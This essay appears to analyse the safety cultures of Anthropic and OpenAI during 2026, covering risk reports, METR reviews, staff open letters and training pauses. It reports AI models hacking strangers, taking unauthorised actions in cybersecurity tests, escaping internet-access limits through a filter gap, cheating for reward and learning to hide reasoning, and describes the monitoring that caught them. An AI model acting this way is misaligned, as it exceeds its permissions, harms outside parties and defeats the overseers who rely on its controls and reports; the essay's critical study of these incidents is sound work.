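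Anthropic has not always responded this way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that explanation. The misconfigured test may well have made the hacking possible, but it does not explain why Claude took the opportunity.

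### METR's review of the risk report

In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

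Anthropic's culture therefore doesn't deserve much credit for the absence of a catastrophe so far, because the company's models are too weak to cause one. Anthropic has not yet had to show that its habits work, as a carrier crew does by avoiding accidents over a million engine settings, and its models are improving quickly.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Some of the report's shortcomings are also due to the state of the science. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether good results on alignment tests only mean that models have learned to pass them. Even a company with a perfect safety culture would struggle to write a report that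 ruled out misalignment, though it might decide to develop its models more slowly until it could.

Anthropic slowed some of its training in September, but its overall pace has risen. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, even as Amodei called for a slower pace. This is consistent with his essays, which argue that one company should not slow down much alone. But the faster pace leaves less and less time for each safety decision, although Anthropic's leaders want more time more strongly than other companies' leaders do.

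### Publishing its own mistakes

Anthropic didn't have to disclose most of these problems. The eleven-month gap is public because Anthropic included it in a 186-page report. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, the company also disclosed several other embarrassing facts there. It had directly trained on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. It had let grading considerably influence the models' written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their thinking. In one instance, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring.

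Staff had shown this kind of openness a year earlier. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with a review by two of its own employees and another by METR. In Westrum's terms, the company was actively seeking bad news about itself before its policy required it to.

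The disclosures are weaker evidence that Anthropic prevents mistakes. Each of these mistakes was found after it happened, and a proactive organisation would have stopped more of them beforehand. Still, people at a company that publishes its errors have less reason to hide future ones.

### Staff who disagree in public

In September 2026, the alignment leader Evan Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's criticism, and neither seems to have lost his job over it. Hubinger had shared his concerns publicly before. Writing as evhub (2025), he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a version of a document written for an internal audience. He thought current models were mostly well aligned, but explained why he remained very worried about later ones. He thanked 19 people for comments and discussion, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

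This is far better than the treatment of the three OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in October, if their account is right. But Westrum's criterion is how an organization treats people who bring unwelcome news, and Hubinger and Marks were expressing a worry that Amodei shares and has written about at length. A better test is how managers treat an employee who says that next Tuesday's launch should wait a month, and outsiders can see much less of that.

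Shared belief may also make some warnings harder to hear. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article saying that Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole staff. Regular talks by a worried chief executive should help keep people alert, but they could also reduce conceptual slack if staff get their picture of the danger from one person. Hubinger's document is some evidence against this, since he was arguing with colleagues about how hard the problem is.

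Amodei also answers critics outside the company. In October Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed inconsistent with its fears, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of the pause promise. In a long reply, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled three of them better, including the letter to Congress, and defended the others as ordinary business or necessary flexibility. He also wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism almost every day. Mowshowitz, who praised the reply, considers the company's safety culture "relatively strong" but "still inadequate".

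Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of attempts to build superintelligence, is less forgiving. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that people who choose to build such a dangerous technology must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to force them to build it. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Mowshowitz likewise found that the share-sale documents barely mentioned existential risk. Employees presumably notice if their leaders are more candid in essays than with investors, and they may conclude that the fear matters less when money is involved.

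### Evaluators with laptops

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR much the same access as its employees have. The six evaluators have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some narrow kinds of information, such as customer data.

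The terms had already been improving. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests in September. It could have vetoed the October review of its risk report but removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. Anthropic gave up the veto under the new agreement.

Redaction remains a problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information might help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason for somebody who fears a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also give it. METR could describe what was missing and give its main conclusions, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

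Embedded evaluators provide some of what Anthropic's staff lack, because they don't have to launch anything and METR's staff are less likely than employees to be thinking about the share price. But six people cannot check the work of a whole company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

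### Anthropic by Westrum's marks

The verdicts below are tentative, and different evidence could change each of them:

| Mark | Closest type | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Generative in intention, bureaucratic in some of its testing | Staff find the next hole in a safeguard within days |
| Messengers with bad news | Generative for worries about the future, unknown for objections to a launch | A record of what happened to people who asked for a delay |
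| Responsibility | Unknown | Reports of danger that came from product engineers, not only from safety staff |
| Links between departments | Probably generative among researchers, otherwise unknown | METR's evaluators describe how warnings travel between teams |
| Failure | Mostly generative, with lapses such as the letter to Congress | The same kind of mistake keeps appearing in later risk reports |
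| New ideas | Generative | Anthropic quietly drops the embedded evaluators or restricts their access |

On Hudson's ladder, Anthropic is roughly a proactive organisation with some gaps at the calculative stage below. Hudson doubted that an organisation could skip a stage, and the hole in the filter supports his view. Anthropic's staff were worried enough for a generative culture but had not kept up the routine checks that belong to the calculative stage.

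### Why one company cannot settle the question

Anthropic differs from OpenAI in much more than its staff's fear of AI catastrophe. Its leaders share the fear and can act on it, its founders chose one another after working together elsewhere, and it has a different legal structure and different customers. Any of these could explain why it publishes more of its mistakes. Its leaders' authority is an especially likely explanation, because a worried researcher cannot decide alone to release a 186-page risk report or let METR into the building.

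Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much slack its safety teams have. The documents show that particular tests were rushed, but a company with $131 billion may give its safety researchers more people and chips than most of its rivals do. If it does, its better culture would be evidence that slack is valuable.

Openness also distorts the comparison. Suppose one company makes 20 serious mistakes in a year and publishes 15 of them, while another makes 40 and publishes 5. Judged by published mistakes, the second company looks three times as careful as the first, though it made twice as many. Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from Anthropic, so counting known mistakes would penalize it for its openness, which is one of the best features of its culture.

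Comparisons inside the company would be more informative. Its teams are presumably not all equally busy, and every team is busier before a launch than after it. Researchers could count how often people investigate an odd result in busy and quiet weeks, and ask in confidence how worried each person is. If the most worried people investigate as often in busy weeks as in quiet ones while their calmer colleagues stop, fear is making up for some of the missing time and resources, but not if everyone stops. METR's evaluators, who have laptops and desks at Anthropic, may be the first outsiders able to find out.

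## Can convinced staff win time and authority for safety?

Employees who fear a catastrophe can press their managers for later deadlines, more computing power or the right to stop a training run. If this works, their conviction reduces the shortage of time and resources, and it matters less whether conviction can also make up for that shortage.

The leading AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, after many of their employees had publicly worried about the pace. But most of the slowdowns also followed alarming incidents, and some of the executives in charge already shared the worry, so it is hard to tell how much the staff influenced these decisions.

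### Why companies listen to their researchers

Very few people can do frontier AI research. Curi reports that competition for the best has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Employers also offer them favourable share-vesting terms and mostly let them write what they like about the AI race on X. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

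Staff might win time for safety by threatening to leave. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that delaying a release by a month would cost a company $200 million, and that losing a leading researcher would cost it $10 million. The company should agree to the delay if it would otherwise lose more than 20 such researchers. If managers think that only one in four of those threatening to leave would really go, more than 80 would have to threaten to leave to persuade them.

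Losing a safety tester might cost the company only $2 million, because it could still train and sell its models. At that figure, it would take more than 100 testers to win the same delay, or more than 400 if managers doubted the threat, and few safety teams are that large. The people who build the models have the most power to win time, so the chance of a delay depends heavily on whether they also fear a catastrophe.

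Fear can also make a threat to quit less believable. Like Hirschman's officials during the Vietnam War, a worried engineer may want to stay whatever the managers decide, and the managers may know it.

Nor does staff power always favour safety. OpenAI's employees used it most effectively in November 2023, to get Sam Altman back as chief executive.

Job candidates with competing offers also have some influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit, which would mislead other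 companies about how much it matters to recruits.

Candidates can also read a company's risk report before they apply, but they can't easily find out whether its testers have time to spare. Competition for recruits will therefore probably do more to make companies publish risk reports than to make them give testers extra time.

### From 13 signatures to more than a thousand

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew a lot about the dangers of their systems that the public did not. They also argued that whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly covered illegal acts, and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

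The 13 signatories asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked them to support open criticism and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. These changes would have let staff speak more freely, but would not have given them more time for safety work. Six of the signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

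Two years later, employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in their own names. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, the day the letter came out. The count later reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

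They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted slowing down to be an option if AI systems began improving faster than people could understand or control them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement also explains why the signatories did not simply ask their own employers to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In a comment published with it, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time but nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

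Critics soon objected that the industry could in theory stop the work it was asking Washington to stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this complaint along with suspicions that the industry was virtue signalling and seeking rules that favour the big companies, and finds merit in all of these criticisms. The first complaint is a little unfair to most of the signatories, who could not have stopped anything, but fairer to Amodei, who could at least have delayed his own company's models.

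The growth from 13 signatures to more than a thousand suggests that speaking about the danger had become much safer, but the staff had gained less power than those numbers imply. The 2024 letter asked employers to give something up, while the 2026 statement asked the government to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 statement within hours, and an employee takes little risk by signing a statement that the chief executive has signed too.

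The government has done some of what the signatories wanted. Amodei welcomed its agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and wrote that a White House accord had recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A hotline may well be useful, but it doesn't give engineers more time to repeat tests.

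### What researchers changed at OpenAI

Better evidence of staff influence comes from a case in which researchers and an executive initially disagreed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry. Some of the company's researchers openly criticised the group, and Brockman dropped the plan.

Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped change OpenAI's approach to regulation. The company had resisted regulation and opposed candidates who supported it, but later worked more closely with lawmakers in several states. It backed an Illinois bill on transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

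OpenAI explained this differently. A spokesperson said its policy positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast that technology is advancing. The two explanations are compatible, since the researchers are usually the first to see what the technology can do. Curi's sources also said executives had adapted to a growing political backlash. Once some regulation looked inevitable, it made sense to shape the rules instead of fighting them.

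The researchers have a reason to exaggerate their influence, but some people who had no wish to flatter them also thought they had a lot. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers at Anthropic had similarly complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

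Still, these were fairly small concessions. Brockman's $25 million is a small fraction of what a company may pay to keep one star researcher, and supporting a bill doesn't delay a model. The California bill could matter more in the long run, because outside auditors can require things that safety staff can only request.

### Pauses after incidents

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work on new models:

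| Pause | Trigger | Length | What stopped | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks | Some reinforcement learning | The company |
| Anthropic, announced around 1 September | Unauthorised actions by its models during cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, longer for some riskier training | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | The company |
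| OpenAI, September | A model got around the limits on its internet access | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The company |
| Anthropic, announced on 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | The company, announced by Amodei |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) explains that models sometimes learn to get the reward by cheating, and that both companies traced part of the trouble to this kind of training. Pausing it therefore addressed a likely cause.

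The first three pauses mostly fit the reactive stage of Hudson's ladder, since each followed something that had already gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause is a partial exception because it was partly a response to a test result, before the harm that result warned of had occurred. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives preliminary evidence of these abilities as one of two reasons for concern, alongside the breach.

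Time magazine's summary of the August announcement, in Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), adds that OpenAI had shifted resources to safety. If so, safety staff got more resources as well as two weeks of time. Time alone would have helped them less, since Leike's team had run short of chips rather than time.

Anthropic's pause involved a larger change in people's jobs. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave some pretraining researchers security work, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This is better than setting a return date, because a team that is behind automatically gets more time. The moves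 had begun in April, three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused all of them.

OpenAI's September pause is one example of a good reaction. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how an AI agent used a gap in the network filters to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in about three minutes later. The company then abandoned the training run and said it would start a new one, with more safeguards, only when it was confident in them. It also said it expected to pause again.

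Some of the new controls also provide authority to stop work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added monitoring designed to warn its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and to pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the problem in that time. A worried engineer therefore no longer has to persuade a manager to stop the work. This is a little like the sailor's right to halt flight operations, but it covers only problems the monitoring can detect.

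Nolan reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the summer's pauses were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*, writing, "Next time let's do it proactively." It is hard to give the statement much credit, because the breach came first and prompted both the statement and OpenAI's pause. Condon dates OpenAI's first halt to July, the same month the statement appeared. The signatures may have made it easier for executives to pause, but the incidents would probably have led to some kind of pause anyway.

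### Anthropic's November delay

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is the best candidate for a proactive delay. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and had therefore put off pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.) In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he added that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had led to the delay.

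In recent months, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving over 100 more, including several senior leaders.

Moving staff to safety work may matter more than the delay. A hundred people do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks, but 100 if they stay for a year. They will be less productive at first, because someone who is good at making a model faster may know little about finding deception in it. The move also reduces production pressure, because they would otherwise have been building the next model.

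Two further measures affected models that Anthropic had already trained. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had restricted its own staff's use of one model pending further testing.

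Anthropic's original scaling policy might have required a similar wait. In November, however, the leaders chose to wait, and if they had decided not to, a worried engineer would have had no promise to hold them to.

The delay may also have been less proactive than Amodei suggests. It came four months after Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, so Anthropic had recent evidence that its models could misbehave outside a laboratory. The company also faced outside pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe AI company. Still, it is better for leaders to act on last summer's warning before training a stronger model than to wait for the next accident.

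### Is six weeks long enough?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks it will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

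It disappears largely because other research continues. In a footnote quoted by Rojas, Amodei says that Anthropic has not paused smaller experiments and expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

Lifland sees more promise in another of Amodei's measures. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if a company did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He says all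 these numbers are very uncertain.

A repeated wait does more than a single one because it slows every step. It also gives the safety staff time, which they badly lack. If Anthropic finished such a model every 12 weeks, testers would have two weeks out of every 12 to study the newest model before anyone used it to build the next.

However, Lifland is measuring how long dangerous AI takes to arrive, not how much safety work people get done first. Six weeks is enough to repeat a three-day test many times, fix the network filters or look for another hole like the one that nobody noticed for eleven months. It is far too short for a six-month laboratory trial on biological weapons or for solving alignment, which Lifland thinks will take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China.

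Amodei still rejects a complete halt. Someone who agrees with him could reasonably see six weeks as a serious sacrifice, while someone who agrees with Lifland would value it mostly as practice.

### Can anyone check?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has delayed anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved its chips to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company could call an ordinary gap in its schedule a pause. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

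That reply gives staff power that doesn't depend on persuading their managers. If hundreds of worried engineers know whether the chips are running, a chief executive would take a big risk by lying about it. But a company could exaggerate the delay without lying. Few employees know what the schedule would have been otherwise, and most of those who do are managers.

METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could compare the old schedule with the new one and ask the 100 reassigned people in February whether they are still doing safety work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

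Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or welcomed the extra care. Rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic, which the company had not confirmed, also circulated that weekend, so the rise cannot be attributed to the delay alone. But it at least weakens the excuse that shareholders would never accept a pause.

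### Did the staff win the time, or did their leaders give it?

The news reports attribute the pauses to the companies without identifying who first argued for them. Staff may have persuaded reluctant leaders, but leaders may also have acted on their own fears, or both groups may have reacted to the same incidents.

The second explanation fits Anthropic well. Amodei was worried long before the petition and did not need persuading, though he may have found it easier to move 100 people to safety work because so many of them agreed with it. A leader who tried this with unwilling staff might have lost some of them to a rival.

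Abdullahi's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026) reported on 9 September the warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, 11 days before the company's second pause began. Pachocki is an employee, but he is also one of the most powerful people at OpenAI, so the pause would count as a victory for staff only under a very broad definition of "staff".

Rivals may also have made it easier for one another to delay. OpenAI had already lost time to its pauses when Anthropic announced its delay, so Anthropic gave up less of its position by waiting. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they described a similar step with OpenAI's next flagship model. This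 may refer to the September pause, which *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions in connection with their essay.

Conviction probably helped create slack in 2026, but mainly through people who already had authority. The evidence that other employees changed their company's politics is stronger than the evidence that they changed its schedule. No public case shows an ordinary engineer at either company being refused a launch delay and then getting it because colleagues threatened to leave.

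### Does slack won this way last?

One of OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks and the other 11 days. By the start of September, Anthropic had resumed most of the reinforcement learning it had stopped. A short pause can still have lasting effects if people use it to build something, and both companies had better monitoring after their pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, states that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

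The extra time is easier to lose. Managers may press their teams harder afterwards to recover the missing weeks, which is how the capability trap begins. January could also become the kind of deadline that NASA's engineers faced after Columbia. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. That promise would be easier to trust if the company published how much progress it requires, since it already has exit criteria for its reassigned product teams.

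The staff's bargaining power may not last either, because it depends on scarce skills. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems could do most of the researchers' work, staff could lose their influence just as the systems they fear become most powerful. In the earlier example, it took more than 20 determined researchers to win a month's delay when each departure cost the company $10 million. If automation reduced that cost to $1 million, it would take more than 200.

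People who want lasting slack therefore have a reason to use their influence to establish rules while they still have that influence. A company's own rule is better than nothing, but Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Amodei now proposes laws that would let the government block the training or use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk, and would give outside evaluators access to every frontier developer. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he also wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test models. If a law required a 60-day wait before each new model could help to build the next, testers would still have that time after the most worried people had left.
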